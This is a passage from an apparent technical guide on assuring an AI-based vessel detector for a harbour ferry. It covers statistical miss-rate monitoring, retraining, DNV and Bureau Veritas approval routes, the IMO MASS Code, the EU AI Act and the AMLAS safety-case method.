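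The other source has to be independent. Markussen and colleagues argue that people can detect an unsafe condition regardless of its cause only if the means of detection are completely independent of the software concerned. If the ferry's radar and detector run on the same computer, one fault could make both show an empty harbour, and comparing them would not reveal the fault.

Accidents and near misses reveal problems that the other measures leave out, such as a crew that ignores alarms, a ferry that stops too slowly, or a kayak, which the claim didn't cover. But they are the last measure to show that a detector has got worse. Suppose one missed vessel in 50 leads to a near miss. The five ferries meet about 18,000 vessels a year, so a 1% miss rate would cause about four near misses a year and a 3% rate about eleven. The owner might need a year to notice the difference, and at the 3% rate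 the detector would have missed more than 500 vessels by then.

### An alarm for missed vessels

Comparing the detector's output with another source gives a much earlier warning. Suppose eight of the ten vessels each ferry meets in a day carry a position transmitter. The five ferries then collect 40 reference encounters a day, or 400 in ten days. The expected number of misses over those ten days is 4 if the detector misses 1% of these vessels, and 12 if it misses 3%.

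The actual number will vary. If misses are independent and rare, the chance of exactly k misses when the expected number is λ approximately follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

The chance that an alarm set at nine or more misses will sound is 1 minus the sum of the chances of 0 to 8 misses. This is about 2% with λ = 4 and about 84% with λ = 12.

| Alarm sounds at | False alarm in a ten-day period (1% miss rate) | Alarm in a ten-day period if the miss rate is 3% |
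|---|---|---|
| 7 misses | 11% | 95% |
| 8 misses | 5% | 91% |
| 9 misses | 2% | 84% |
| 10 misses | 1% | 76% |

A year has about 36 such periods, so with a limit of nine, the owner can expect slightly less than one false alarm a year. Checking the previous ten days every morning would cause more false alarms, because each morning is another chance for the count to reach nine.

A longer period separates the two rates better. Over 20 days, an alarm set at 15 misses sounds falsely about 2% of the time and catches the 3% rate about 98% of the time, but the owner waits longer for the answer. A severe failure shows up sooner. If the detector suddenly missed 10% of vessels, it would miss four a day, and the ninth miss would come after little more than two days on average.

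One ferry would need 50 days to collect 400 reference encounters. Pooling encounters from all five ferries is faster, but a fault on one ferry can go unnoticed. If a dirty lens raises the miss rate to 3% on a single ferry, the fleet's expected misses rise only from 4 to 5.6, and the alarm sounds in about 11% of periods. The owner should therefore also keep a separate count for each ferry.

The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, but one hazy afternoon can cause several. If the correlation of 0.1 from the earlier example applied to all 40 encounters in a day, the variance of the count would be almost five times as large. Nine misses would then be little more than one standard deviation above the expected four, and false alarms would be common. Before relying on the limit of nine, the owner should check how much the count varied over several periods when the detector was known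 to be working well.

### Vessels missing from the reference

The alarm has a more serious flaw, which is that it counts only vessels with a transmitter. The ferries also meet ten vessels a day that have none, and if the detector misses one of these, nothing enters the count. The claim that the owner is actually monitoring is narrower than the safety claim:

*By day, with visibility above 1 km, at most 1% of vessels longer than 5 m **that carry a working transmitter** are still unreported at 300 m.*

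The vessels this leaves out are mostly small, and small boats are probably the hardest to detect. Suppose the detector misses 1% of vessels with transmitters but 10% of those without. In ten days it misses 4 of the 400 vessels with transmitters and 10 of the 100 without. Its true miss rate is 14/500, or 2.8%, but the owner's screen shows four misses, as expected. If the detector got worse and missed 30% of the vessels without transmitters, the screen would still show four misses.

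Using radar as the reference only partly closes the gap, because small wooden or plastic boats may return only a weak echo. A boat that both the radar and the detector miss is still not counted.

A drop in the number of vessels without transmitters that the detector reports can suggest that its miss rate has risen. Over ten days, it reports 90 such vessels at a 10% miss rate and 70 at a 30% miss rate. Bad weather could also cause a drop of that size, but it is a good reason to look at the recordings.

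Better evidence requires direct observation. An observer on one ferry sees two vessels without transmitters a day, so collecting the 59 encounters without a miss that support a 5% limit would take about 30 days. A hired boat making 15 approaches a day could provide 59 encounters in four days, but all would involve the same boat. Until the owner has such evidence, the claim about vessels without transmitters should be treated as uncertain, however long the alarm stays silent.

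### One retraining, claim by claim

Suppose the alarm sounds after 12 misses in ten days. Nine of the missed vessels are low, black tour boats that have just started operating in the harbour, and the detector typically detects them only at 200 metres. The detector is frozen, so the surroundings have changed.

The crews can deal with the immediate danger by slowing down so that a ferry and a tour boat approach each other at no more than 6 metres per second. The gap then shrinks by 180 metres in the 30 seconds a ferry needs, so a report at 200 metres is early enough. Meanwhile, the supplier films the tour boats from a ferry for a week, labels the images and retrains the detector.

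| Claim | Status after retraining | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| The camera and cables deliver good images | Survives | None, if the equipment is unchanged |
| The ferry needs 30 seconds to decide and stop | Survives | None, if the crew's procedure is unchanged |
| The planner responds correctly to reports | Survives conditionally | Check that the new version meets the same contract, including steady tracking |
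| The data cover the operating conditions | Reopened | Count encounters again, with tour boats in every kind of light |
| The test labels are accurate | Reopened for new images | Have a second team label a sample |
| Training and test images are separate | Reopened | Compare the voyages and dates in the two sets |
| Every image and version is traceable | Reopened for new material | Record the new images and the new version |
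| Reports reach the crew without delay | Reopened | Time the new version on the ferry's own computer |
| At most 1% of vessels are unreported at 300 m | Old evidence lapses | Run a new test in all claimed conditions |
| False alarms stay below the agreed rate | Old evidence lapses | Repeat the hours of testing |

DNV argues in *AssuranceOps* that limiting new assurance to the affected modules avoids costly re-certification. For the ferry, this saves some work on the camera, the stopping distance and the planner. But almost everything about the detector must be reassessed, and the new test cannot be limited to tour boats, because retraining can change the detector's response to any image. For example, a version that finds black boats earlier might find white ones later than before.

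Engineers usually look for such side effects by regression testing, which means rerunning the old tests to check that the results have not changed. Markussen and colleagues point out that this is difficult with AI systems that can give different results for the same input. It is also difficult with a retrained detector, because some of its results are supposed to change.

The supplier can instead compare the two versions vessel by vessel. Suppose the old version missed 12 vessels in the 400 recorded encounters and the new version misses three, but the old version reported two of those three in time. Although the total has improved a lot, the supplier still needs to know why the new version misses those two. Murray and colleagues call the search for such causes "backtracking" and list it, along with deciding which version to release, among the challenges of using machine learning on ships.

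This comparison does not establish the 1% claim. A test that allows three misses needs 773 encounters, which should be new. The supplier can collect them by running the new version in the background while the crews keep using the old one. At 40 reference encounters a day, this takes about 20 days, and the supplier again needs an observer for vessels without transmitters.

The owner could then install the new version on one ferry before the others (a canary deployment). The old version should stay available in case the new one fails. If the crews go back to the old version, they also have to go back to the lower speed, because it still reports tour boats too late.

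### Who decides on a new version

According to Murray and colleagues, the regulatory frameworks for ships in 2022 did not define what developers, approval authorities and crews should each do when a model changes. Bureau Veritas has since defined some of these responsibilities. Under its guidelines, the deployer, here the ferry's owner, reports to the provider any incident that calls for a corrective update. The deployer also records the reason for each update, the new test results, the reassessed risks and the people it notified. A change that affects the operational context requires a new approval.

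Bureau Veritas's sample maintenance report shows how easily an update can raise that question. It describes a detector retrained, after feedback from operators, to find small vessels better at night and in moderate fog. The ferry's claim covers only daylight and visibility above 1 km, and installing such an update would not by itself change those limits. But if the owner then started night crossings that relied on the detector, the operating conditions would change and the ferry would need a new approval.

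Because RP-0671 does not cover the assurance of organisations' work processes, the contract between owner and supplier should name the person who makes each decision. The ferry's master should be able to stop relying on the detector at once, without asking anybody. The supplier has an interest in the result, so it should be able to propose a new version but not release it alone. The owner can decide on release after somebody independent has checked the test, and should involve the classification society or authority if the operating conditions or the agreed limits change. This arrangement deliberately makes stopping easier than restarting, because an unnecessary stop causes some delays, whereas a premature release puts passengers at risk.

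## From recommended practice to an approved ship perception system

Even with good evidence for every claim about the ferry's detector, the owner needs permission to rely on it. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, has to accept any change to the required crew, and a classification society such as DNV checks the technology. DNV's approval process uses a guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships and a newer family of class notations.

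### Concept qualification and system qualification

DNV's *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* (2021), or CG-0264, is a 110-page class guideline that replaced a 2018 edition. Its two main processes are concept qualification, which examines a whole ship and how its owner wants to operate it, and system qualification, which examines a piece of new technology.

The process the ferry needs depends on how the owner wants to use the detector. If it only draws boxes on a screen and the lookout stays on the bridge, the required crew does not change, and the supplier can seek a system qualification that is independent of any ship. According to DNV's *Autoremote systems*, this qualification can lead to a type approval for the product.

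An owner who wants the detector to replace the lookout needs a concept qualification and the flag state's explicit approval, because the plan conflicts with the rules on minimum crew. System qualification becomes part of this larger process and can lead to a product certificate.

DNV's *Autoremote vessels* lists what DNV examines in a concept qualification: the concept of operations, the philosophies for safety, design and maintenance, the strategies for verification and validation, and the test reports. The ferry's concept of operations would describe the route, the visibility limit and who is on the bridge. Its test reports would include the number of missed vessels.

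DNV acts as a third-party verifier in this process. DNV bases CG-0264 on an International Maritime Organization (IMO) circular, MSC.1/Circ.1455, which explains how a flag state can approve an alternative to an existing rule. The flag state may not take part for some small craft. DNV then helps the owner compare the craft's safety with that of other craft of the same size and use.

The target is a level of safety at least equal to that of a conventional ship. This is hard to apply to perception because it requires knowing how well the human lookout performs. Suppose, as an invented example, that observers record 1,000 encounters and the lookout fails to report 10 vessels before they come within 300 metres. Her true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. A detector that misses 1.5% of vessels might therefore be better or worse than she is, and testing only the detector cannot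 show which.

### The AROS notations

DNV announced its Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS) notations in December 2024, and they took effect on 1 January 2025. They cover navigation, engineering, operational and safety functions. Each notation also records the mode of operation and whether people control the function from on board, off the ship or both. DNV's *AROS Class Notations* gives the example AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC), which apparently stands for navigation with decision support and supervised autonomy, under hybrid control.

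DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* distinguishes four modes by how much the system can do without a person. The last two columns of the table apply these modes to the ferry.

| Mode | Division of work | On the ferry | Who might notice a missed boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A person operates the ship from elsewhere | An operator ashore watches video with boxes drawn on it | The operator, if the boat is visible on the screen |
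| Decision support | The system advises and a person decides | The crew see an alarm and choose whether to brake | The lookout |
| Supervised autonomy | The system acts without waiting, and a person can override it | The ferry brakes by itself while a crew member supervises | The supervisor, if she is also watching the water |
| Full autonomy | A person intervenes only in exceptional circumstances | The ferry crosses by itself | Probably nobody |

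Supervised autonomy is weak against missed detections. The system reports its planned manoeuvres to the supervisor in real time so that she can stop a bad one. But if the detector misses a boat, the system has no manoeuvre to report, and the ferry continues as if the water were empty.

The effect of a given miss rate therefore depends on the mode. The ferry's detector misses roughly 36 vessels each year. If a lookout catches nine in ten of them (another invented figure), about four go undetected, compared with all 36 under full autonomy.

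An AROS notation combines the risk-based process of CG-0264 with a set of functional requirements, which state what a ship must be able to do but leave the design open. In DNV's examples, the ship must be able to respond to abnormal events, and to monitor and respond to incidents that might harm people, the environment or the ship. DNV senior principal engineer Are Jørgensen calls the risk-based approach "deliberately broad" because detailed requirements could not cover every novel concept. DNV can also evaluate the safety of pilot tests, so that suppliers can try unproven ideas without endangering anyone.

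### What the approval route asks of a detector

The public descriptions of these documents cover object detection only briefly. CG-0264 covers four types of concept. In one, a navigational watch with decision support, technology might take over tasks such as lookout. The other three move the navigational or engineering watch to a control centre ashore. The guideline's technical sections deal with remote control of navigation and engineering, the control centre and the communication links, and none is devoted to perception.

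DNV's public account of the AROS requirements contains no detection distance, maximum miss rate or minimum number of test encounters. Vogler, Sames and colleagues, all from DNV, write in the abstract of a paper on the notations that the industry still needs, among other things, more detailed and quantitative performance metrics and more robust and standardised tests.

The recommended practices on AI could supply some of the missing detail, but the approval route does not appear to require them. The 2021 edition of CG-0264 predates RP-0665 and RP-0671, which DNV published in 2023. It could have cited RP-0510, but it is not on GlobalSpec's list of documents that do, which may be incomplete. The AROS rules are recent enough to cite all three practices, but DNV names CG-0264 as the supporting guideline for these rules and mentions none of the AI practices.

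The practices are therefore most likely optional. The ferry's supplier could offer an assessment under RP-0665 as evidence in a system qualification, and DNV might well welcome it. But a buyer cannot infer from an AROS notation that anyone has assessed the ship's detector against RP-0665, so the contract should specify whether an assessment is required.

### The autonomous ferry study

The most detailed public example of DNV's method on a ship is the 2024 study by Glomsrud and colleagues at DNV, the company Zeabuz and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). It concerns an unnamed passenger ferry that follows a fixed path and avoids collisions by changing its speed, not by steering around other vessels.

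The team first described the ferry's use, the vessels and obstacles it could expect to meet, and the people with an interest in it. They analysed possible losses and hazards and derived one main requirement for the crossing, that the ferry must keep a safe minimum distance from every obstacle. They then divided the system into parts.

The situational awareness system estimates where the ferry and the obstacles are and where they are going. The motion planning control system, or planner, uses these estimates to plan what the ferry should do next, then sends a command to the dynamic positioning system, which controls the ferry's movement. The planner has overall responsibility for avoiding collisions, even though the other systems do part of the work.

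The team used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for unsafe control actions even when no part has broken, to find out what the planner depends on. They found that the planner might send no order, or might order the wrong speed, position or heading. They traced these errors to four kinds of cause: wrong settings from the people in charge, faults in the planner itself, wrong information from situational awareness, and a positioning system that does not carry out the order accurately. The planner's contract includes the assumption that every cause except its own faults is absent, and other parts have to guarantee this.

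| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Person or system responsible for the ferry | None listed | The route is valid and the minimum distance is safe |
| Situational awareness | Obstacles have the properties and behaviour relevant to the location | Data on obstacles and on the ferry are accurate enough |
| Planner | The settings are valid, it receives all obstacle and ferry data, and the ferry carries out its orders accurately enough | The next order keeps the ferry in a safe state |
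| Dynamic positioning | It receives an order | It carries out the order accurately enough |

The study uses "accurately enough" to mean "within a minimum (agreed) accuracy" but gives no figures. The planner has to allow for any remaining inaccuracy. For example, if situational awareness can place a boat only to within 20 metres, the planner can add 20 metres to the minimum distance.

An extra margin does not help with a boat that situational awareness has not reported, and the contracts are unclear about whether it must report every boat. The planner's contract assumes that the planner receives "all" the obstacle data, but the matching guarantee from situational awareness omits the word "all". A system that reports nine boats accurately and misses a tenth would arguably satisfy its own contract while breaking the planner's assumption.

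This may only be loose wording, since the contracts were still under development. But it matters for perception because a detector can do well on position accuracy and badly on miss rate, or the reverse. Asking McGeorge and Glomsrud's question about links between contracts would reveal the gap. The 2024 study includes a step for checking such links but omits the details for lack of space.

The contract for situational awareness also includes its own assumption about the obstacles at the location. The black tour boats in the hypothetical ferry's harbour would violate that assumption.

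### The planned simulations

Glomsrud and colleagues concluded that watching the real ferry would not provide enough evidence. They proposed combining field trials with simulations of the whole crossing, and running a separate series of simulations for the planner. Simulations can run faster than real time and in parallel, so they can cover rare situations that a ferry might not encounter for years.

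The contract helps in designing these tests. Its assumptions determine which situations the simulations should include. They also show what the simulator has to represent, because they describe everything the planner depends on. The contract's guarantee provides the measure of success, such as the smallest distance between the ferry and another vessel. The team suggested choosing each new test based on earlier results, so that computing time goes to the most informative cases.

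The study produced only a plan, consisting of a set of contracts and a list of the evidence still to be collected. It reports no simulation results and describes how to derive the test scope, success criteria and simulator requirements as a subject of ongoing research. It also leaves the assumptions of the ferry as a whole for later work.

The planner's simulations would have left perception largely untested even if they had gone ahead, because such tests replace situational awareness with a simplified model that passes positions to the planner. The study is also not an assessment against the recommended practices, since it cites neither RP-0671 nor any of the others.

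### What makes a simulator acceptable as evidence

A simulator can be wrong, so its results need supporting evidence. RP-0513 calls for more confidence in a simulation model when more depends on it. If the ferry's owner uses a simulator only to choose which manoeuvres to try on the water, an error wastes trial time, but if the simulator replaces those trials, the same error could lead to a collision.

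DNV divides the assurance of the model itself into three parts. For the ferry's stopping manoeuvre, the team would first check whether the concept includes everything important, such as wind, current and the number of passengers. They would then verify that the program calculates this concept correctly, and finally validate the model by comparing it with real stops. Suppose the simulator predicts that deciding and stopping take 30 seconds, but trials with a full load take 33. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the detector would have to report vessels at 330 metres, and the test at 300 metres would no longer be enough.

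DNV also recommends reusing component models that have already been assured. For example, reusing a model of the ferry's engines could save work on the next ferry of the same type, though the new team would still have to check that the two ferries are similar enough.

RP-0513 covers only physical models, so it could apply to a program that calculates how light and haze affect a camera image, but not to one trained on photographs to generate harbour pictures.

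The simplified model that replaces the detector in simulation also needs checking, because it can have a realistic miss rate but an unrealistic pattern of misses. Suppose it misses a boat in 10% of frames, independently from frame to frame. If a camera takes 30 frames in two seconds, the chance that the model misses the boat in all of them is 0.1^30, so the simulation effectively never tests how the planner handles a boat that stays undetected. A real detector with the same 10% miss rate might miss one boat in ten completely.

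A more realistic model would miss whole vessels as often as the real detector does. That rate has to come from tests of the detector, because the simulation only reproduces the rate the owner sets. If the owner sets it to 1% and simulates 10,000 encounters, the results will include about 100 missed vessels. The simulation can still show how the ferry responds to those misses.

### The AUTONOMAST approval

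In November 2026 ST Engineering, a Singapore technology company, announced that DNV had granted approval in principle under the AROS rules to AUTONOMAST, its kit for converting crewed vessels into uncrewed ones. The kit combines medium-range radar with 360-degree cameras, and the company says it can avoid surface obstacles while following the international collision regulations.

ST Engineering calls the approval a world first under this framework. Ocean News' *DNV Celebrates Advances in Ship Autonomy* reported in 2024, when DNV was still consulting on the AROS notations, that DNV had used CG-0264 for years to evaluate earlier projects. The claim therefore applies to the new notations, not to autonomous ships in general.

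Ozberk (2026), in *ST Engineering’s AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle*, reports that the assessment covered key navigation and safety functions, including how people and the system work together, remote supervision, fallback behaviour and fault handling. The approval confirms that the design is feasible and that there is no significant technical barrier to building it. Ozberk cautions against reading it as permission to operate on every vessel and mission.

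The approval gives a buyer reason to think that the design deserves further work. DNV looked at what the system should do after a fault, which matters because a good fallback can prevent an accident when a sensor fails. The approval is much weaker evidence that the cameras detect small boats at a particular distance.

ST Engineering's announcement, as Ozberk reports it, contains no detection distances, miss rates or false-alarm rates, and it does not mention DNV's AI practices. The closest thing to performance evidence is the company's record of testing uncrewed vessels in the busy Singapore Straits, which it says began in 2008. A 2024 article in Naval News put the total testing time there at more than 10,000 hours.

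That is a lot of experience, but the hours are hard to interpret without knowing how often the system missed a vessel. If a ship met two others an hour (an invented figure), it would have 20,000 encounters in 10,000 hours, and the system could have missed 200 of them or none. The software has also presumably changed many times since 2008, so only some of those hours can apply to the version DNV assessed.

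### Public tests of ship detectors

There appears to be no public assessment of a ship detector against RP-0510, RP-0665 or RP-0671. Suppliers may have private ones, since DNV's clients have little reason to publish their detectors' weaknesses. But outsiders have no worked example of how much evidence would satisfy DNV.

One reason may be that DNV has concentrated on other parts of autonomous ships. According to *AI on Watch*, DNV's joint work on testing navigation systems had so far focused mainly on reasoning and planning. To learn more about perception, DNV helped run a 24-hour student contest at NTNU in March 2025. Nine teams trained detectors on pictures taken from a Hurtigruten ship and sorted the objects into ten classes, such as fishing vessels and rescue vessels.

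The classes separated sailing boats under sail from those using their engines, because the collision regulations treat them differently. DNV told the students to prioritize recall over precision, since missing a boat is worse than misclassifying it. Correct classification matters afterwards, for determining which rule applies.

One team published the results of four experiments. Its best version had a recall of 56% and a precision of 50%, compared with 45.5% and 48% for the version before it. The team credited larger images in particular, which make distant boats easier to detect. But it had also changed the model, training method and training length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of image size.

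These scores are weak evidence of what a commercial detector can do. DNV deliberately supplied only 464 images because the students had so little time, and scores of this kind usually count a boat with the wrong class as a miss. The contest is more useful as an example of how unreliable small tests can be. About 46 images were reserved for testing, of which roughly 14 determined the public ranking and 32 the private one. One team rose from sixth to third between the two rankings, and another from fourth to second. A ferry owner who chose a supplier based on 14 images could easily choose the wrong one.

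### Bureau Veritas's open guidelines

Bureau Veritas's October 2025 guidelines (NI692) are recommendations, like DNV's practices, but they give a much clearer public account of what a supplier would have to submit. A full assessment calls for 18 documents in six groups. The last column of the table below applies them to the ferry.

| Group | Documents | Example for the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Operational description | Operational context; functional analysis; human oversight and automation; roles and responsibilities | Daylight only, with a named person who can switch the detector off |
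| Risk management | Risk assessment; mitigation layers; bias assessment; impact assessment; reassessment | What the crew do if the camera freezes |
| Data | Collection; preprocessing | Where and when each image was taken |
| Model development | Design; evaluation | Miss rate on new encounters |
| System development | Validation; technical environment; implementation | Trials in the harbour with the ferry's own computer |
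| Operation | Monitoring; maintenance | Daily count of missed vessels |

The operational description includes four states. In the normal state, everything works within its limits. In the degraded state, the system can continue with reduced ability, for instance at a lower speed after one camera fails. In the fall-back state, the crew take over or automatic safeguards bring the ship to a condition of minimum risk. The contingency state applies when those measures have also failed. Defining these states is useful for the ferry's owner, who has to decide in advance which faults require the ship to slow down and which require it to stop.

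Bureau Veritas also grades automation from A0, where the system does nothing, to A4, where it acts alone and informs the operator only in an emergency. A detector that draws boxes for the crew would be A1. It would be A2 if it could brake with a crew member's approval, and A3 if it could brake without approval. The owner has to match each grade with a suitable degree of human oversight.

Most of these requests come with filled-in examples, and one shows why a reviewer should compare the documents with each other. According to one table, a sample navigation system may operate in fog, but another table requires visibility of more than 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres). Meteorologists generally define fog as visibility below 1 kilometre, so a crew with both tables could not tell whether to rely on the system in fog.

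#### Data, validation and monitoring

For each dataset, the provider and deployer record its origin, size, dates, earlier processing and likely biases. In Bureau Veritas's example, most of the 50,000 labelled images were taken in daylight, and the ship-tracking data contains few small vessels. People who know the subject should label the data, and others should cross-check the labels where practicable.

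The guidelines also say the training set should not share "instances" with the other sets. If an instance means an image, this rule is weaker than putting whole voyages or weeks in separate sets.

The deployer's validation tests cover reliability, trials under expected conditions, all four states, behaviour outside the intended conditions, compatibility with other equipment, operator training, and operators' ability to stop the system. In the sample report, operators can override the system in 0.78 seconds on average and 0.95 seconds at most, against a limit of 1 second. At the ferry's usual closing speed, a one-second delay would bring it a modest 10 metres closer to an obstacle. The sample report gives no comparable result for missed vessels.

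In operation, the deployer monitors input quality, output accuracy, whether the system stays within its intended use, and how the operators behave. Monitoring the operators is useful because even an unchanged detector can become more dangerous if the crew stops keeping a visual lookout. Automatic safeguards should respond when data are missing or scores fall outside their limits.

Bureau Veritas defines a "silent failure" as one without errors, alerts or detectable anomalies. A perception system that overlooks a kayak fails in this way. Bureau Veritas's sample log includes an error rate for an hour at sea, but not how the correct answers were determined.

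#### How the two societies differ

Bureau Veritas's NI692 excludes the integration of machine-learning systems into larger systems. DNV's RP-0671 starts with the larger system, so the two are partly complementary. Bureau Veritas's list would help the owner notice a missing test report, while DNV's approach would be better at revealing that the ferry travels too fast for a detector that otherwise works.

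The owner of a DNV-classed ferry could use NI692 as a free checklist while preparing for system qualification. It would probably make the first meeting with the supplier more productive, but it would not replace DNV's assessment.

### The IMO code and the EU AI Act

IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* describes it as goal-based and intended to make these ships as safe as conventional ones. DNV's older web pages are out of date in saying that a voluntary code was expected in 2025.

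The code applies to cargo ships, so it does not cover the passenger ferry. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, reports that IMO will consider passenger ships as it gains experience with the voluntary version. IMO aims to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, the ferry's owner depends on the flag state and the process for alternatives described above.

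The MASS Code provision most relevant to a cargo ship requires a self-navigation system to "continuously monitor all information necessary for safe navigation", according to a law firm's account quoted in PortNews' *IMO MASS Code takes effect*. A detector that often misses small boats would make this harder, but the quoted text does not specify an acceptable miss rate. The master keeps overall responsibility, even when ashore. The code does not settle who is liable after a collision, which is another reason to preserve the detector's logs and images.

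A separate proposal published by the Council of the EU could lead to more specific requirements. It asks IMO to develop recommended performance standards for AI systems embedded in navigational and communication equipment. Such standards could apply to the ferry's detector more directly than the MASS Code, but the work has only been proposed.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk category, which depends on a system's function, purpose and context. In its summary of the Act, Bureau Veritas gives autonomous vehicles as an example of a high-risk system, and it classes its own sample ship-navigation system as high-risk too. High-risk systems need strict risk management, documentation, data governance and human oversight. A detector that can stop the ferry is more likely to count as high-risk than one that draws boxes around objects for an alert crew.

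The EU's AI Act amends Directive 2014/90/EU on marine equipment, so some duties may apply to such equipment through marine rules instead of directly through the Act. The owner should find out which rules apply before ordering the detector, because neither an AROS notation nor an assessment under RP-0671 determines the detector's legal category.

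## Comparison with AMLAS

Under DNV's approval route, the ferry's supplier decides how to argue that its detector is safe. The University of York has published a detailed method for making such an argument, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Hawkins and colleagues released it in February 2021, with funding from the university and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity with roots in another classification society. Anyone can read it without an account.

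AMLAS is narrower than RP-0671. It covers a single machine-learning component, mainly one that learns from labelled examples before release, as the ferry's detector does. Following AMLAS produces a safety case for that component, which becomes part of the safety case for the whole ferry.

### The six stages

In every stage, the team carries out activities and keeps the results as artefacts, which are named documents, datasets or models. It then uses the artefacts to fill in an argument pattern, a reusable template for one part of the safety case. The 2021 guidance has 17 activities and 34 artefacts. The table omits the blank patterns, which count as inputs, and the completed arguments, which count as outputs.

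| Stage | Main inputs | Activity | Main outputs | What the pattern claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Decide which safety requirements fall on the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component satisfies these requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Safety requirements for the component | Translate them into requirements on the model; check the translation by expert review or simulation | Requirements on the model; validation results | The translation is valid and the model meets the requirements |
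| 3. Data management | Requirements on the model | Specify, collect and check the data | Data requirements with a justification; three datasets; a log; validation results | The data requirements are sufficient and the data meet them |
| 4. Model learning | Requirements on the model; development and internal test data | Train candidate models, test them and select one | The model; a development log; internal test results | The model passes the internal tests and the development approach is suitable |
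| 5. Model verification | Requirements on the model; the model; verification data | Test the model independently, prove properties of it mathematically, or both | Verification results; a log | The model meets each requirement and the verification is independent |
| 6. Deployment | The model; system safety requirements; descriptions of the system and environment; operational scenarios | Install the model in the system and test it there | Log of erroneous behaviour; integration test results | The component meets its safety requirements after installation and throughout operation |

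The team may have to return to an earlier stage because of a result at a later one. For example, if the ferry's detector fails verification in low sun, the supplier may need more images (Stage 3) or a narrower requirement (Stage 2).

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) restates the method and revises Stage 6. The team now keeps a log of deployment assumptions, such as which computer will run the model and what inputs it will receive, instead of the log of erroneous behaviour. The revised pattern has claims about the computer, the integration tests and assurance throughout the system's life. This suits a ferry whose surroundings keep changing, but the supplier should probably keep the older log as well, because it requires the team to predict the detector's errors and plan a response.

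### Goal Structuring Notation

AMLAS presents its patterns in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way to draw an assurance case as a diagram. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how the team divides a claim into smaller ones, and a solution is an item of evidence. Contexts, assumptions and justifications record the conditions and reasons behind the goals and strategies. One kind of arrow means "supported by" and another means "in context of".

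The table shows part of the ferry's argument. In a diagram, each row would be a box and the last column would become arrows.

| Label | Element | Text | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The detector satisfies its safety requirements in the harbour | Top of the fragment |
| C1 | Context | Daylight, visibility above 1 km, vessels longer than 5 m | G1 |
| A1 | Assumption | The ferry's safety analysis has produced the right requirements | G1 |
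| S1 | Strategy | Argue over missed vessels and false alarms separately | G1 |
| G2 | Goal | At most 1% of vessels are still unreported at 300 m | S1 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Report on 299 independent encounters without a miss | G2 |
| G3 | Goal | False alarms stay below the agreed rate | S1 |

Nothing supports G3 yet, so the diagram would mark it with a small diamond. A reviewer can quickly see this gap in the diagram but might miss it in a 60-page report.

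In a pattern, curly brackets mark text that the team must replace. The pattern behind G1 begins with "{ML component}", which the ferry's supplier would replace with "The detector". Other symbols show where the team must repeat a claim for every requirement or choose between kinds of evidence. A black square on an arrow shows that the link itself needs a further argument. For example, the team must argue that the data are good enough before anyone relies on G2.

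A diagram in this notation can look orderly even when its reasoning is wrong. For example, someone could draw an arrow from a report on false alarms to the claim about missed vessels, which that report does not support.

### From 300 metres to a requirement on the model

In Stage 1, the ferry's team starts with a requirement for the whole system, for example that the ferry must be able to stop before it reaches another vessel. The detector's part is to report vessels by the time they are 300 metres away. This requirement is not yet specific to machine learning, and radar could meet it equally well. The team also considers whether radar or a lookout would catch some of the vessels the detector misses. If so, the requirement can be less strict.

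The team still needs an acceptable miss rate. Paterson and colleagues show how to derive one for a car that has to recognise stop signs. They divide the number of signs a careful human driver might miss in 1,000 miles by the number of signs on such a journey, and account for the car's braking distance and how it combines successive images. They then require the detector to find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Similarly, a ferry owner who would tolerate missing about 36 vessels in 3,650 encounters a year would set the acceptable miss rate at about 1% (the ferry figures are invented).

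The 95% is a percentage of frames, so a detector could meet it while missing one sign in twenty in every frame. The ferry's limit should therefore remain expressed in encounters.

RP-0671 likewise derives requirements from an analysis of the particular system and its risks. Hawkins and colleagues list experts and users among the sources for an acceptable level of risk. The main difference at this step is that DNV's process also gives a say to bystanders, such as the kayaker in the ferry example.

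In Stage 2, the supplier translates the requirement into terms that it can test on a model. AMLAS always calls for requirements on performance, which is a measured quantity such as a miss rate, and on robustness, which is how well the model copes with inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. For the ferry, they could be (with invented limits):

- **Performance:** in at most 1% of encounters, the detector has not reported the vessel to within 3 degrees of its true direction by 300 metres.
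- **Performance:** the detector raises at most one false alarm per ten hours on average.
- **Robustness:** the limit on missed vessels also holds in low sun, in light rain and with some spray on the lens.

The translation can easily lose part of the original meaning. Paterson and colleagues combine their requirements on missed signs, false detections and position into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. They warn that a single value is rarely enough to define safe performance, and the 2021 guidance also warns against relying too heavily on one measure. But they do ask the team to show that the 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements. Showing this would be hard for the ferry, because average precision ignores distance.

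DNV's course on RP-0665 also covers subjects such as security and privacy, which AMLAS includes only where they affect safety. For example, AMLAS would cover security if an intruder could blind the detector, but it would not cover the privacy of people on the quay.

### From the model to its data

AMLAS is especially specific about how data requirements follow from model requirements. It has four kinds of data requirement, which the table illustrates with invented examples for the ferry.

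| Kind | What it concerns | A requirement for the ferry's images |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the data resemble what the system will meet | Every image comes from a camera like the ferry's, at a similar height above the water |
| Completeness | Whether the data cover the expected variations | There are encounters in every feasible combination of light, visibility, rain and spray |
| Accuracy | Whether labels and measurements are right | At most one vessel in a thousand has a missing or incorrect label |
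| Balance | How the samples are distributed | Each type of vessel appears in at least 200 encounters |

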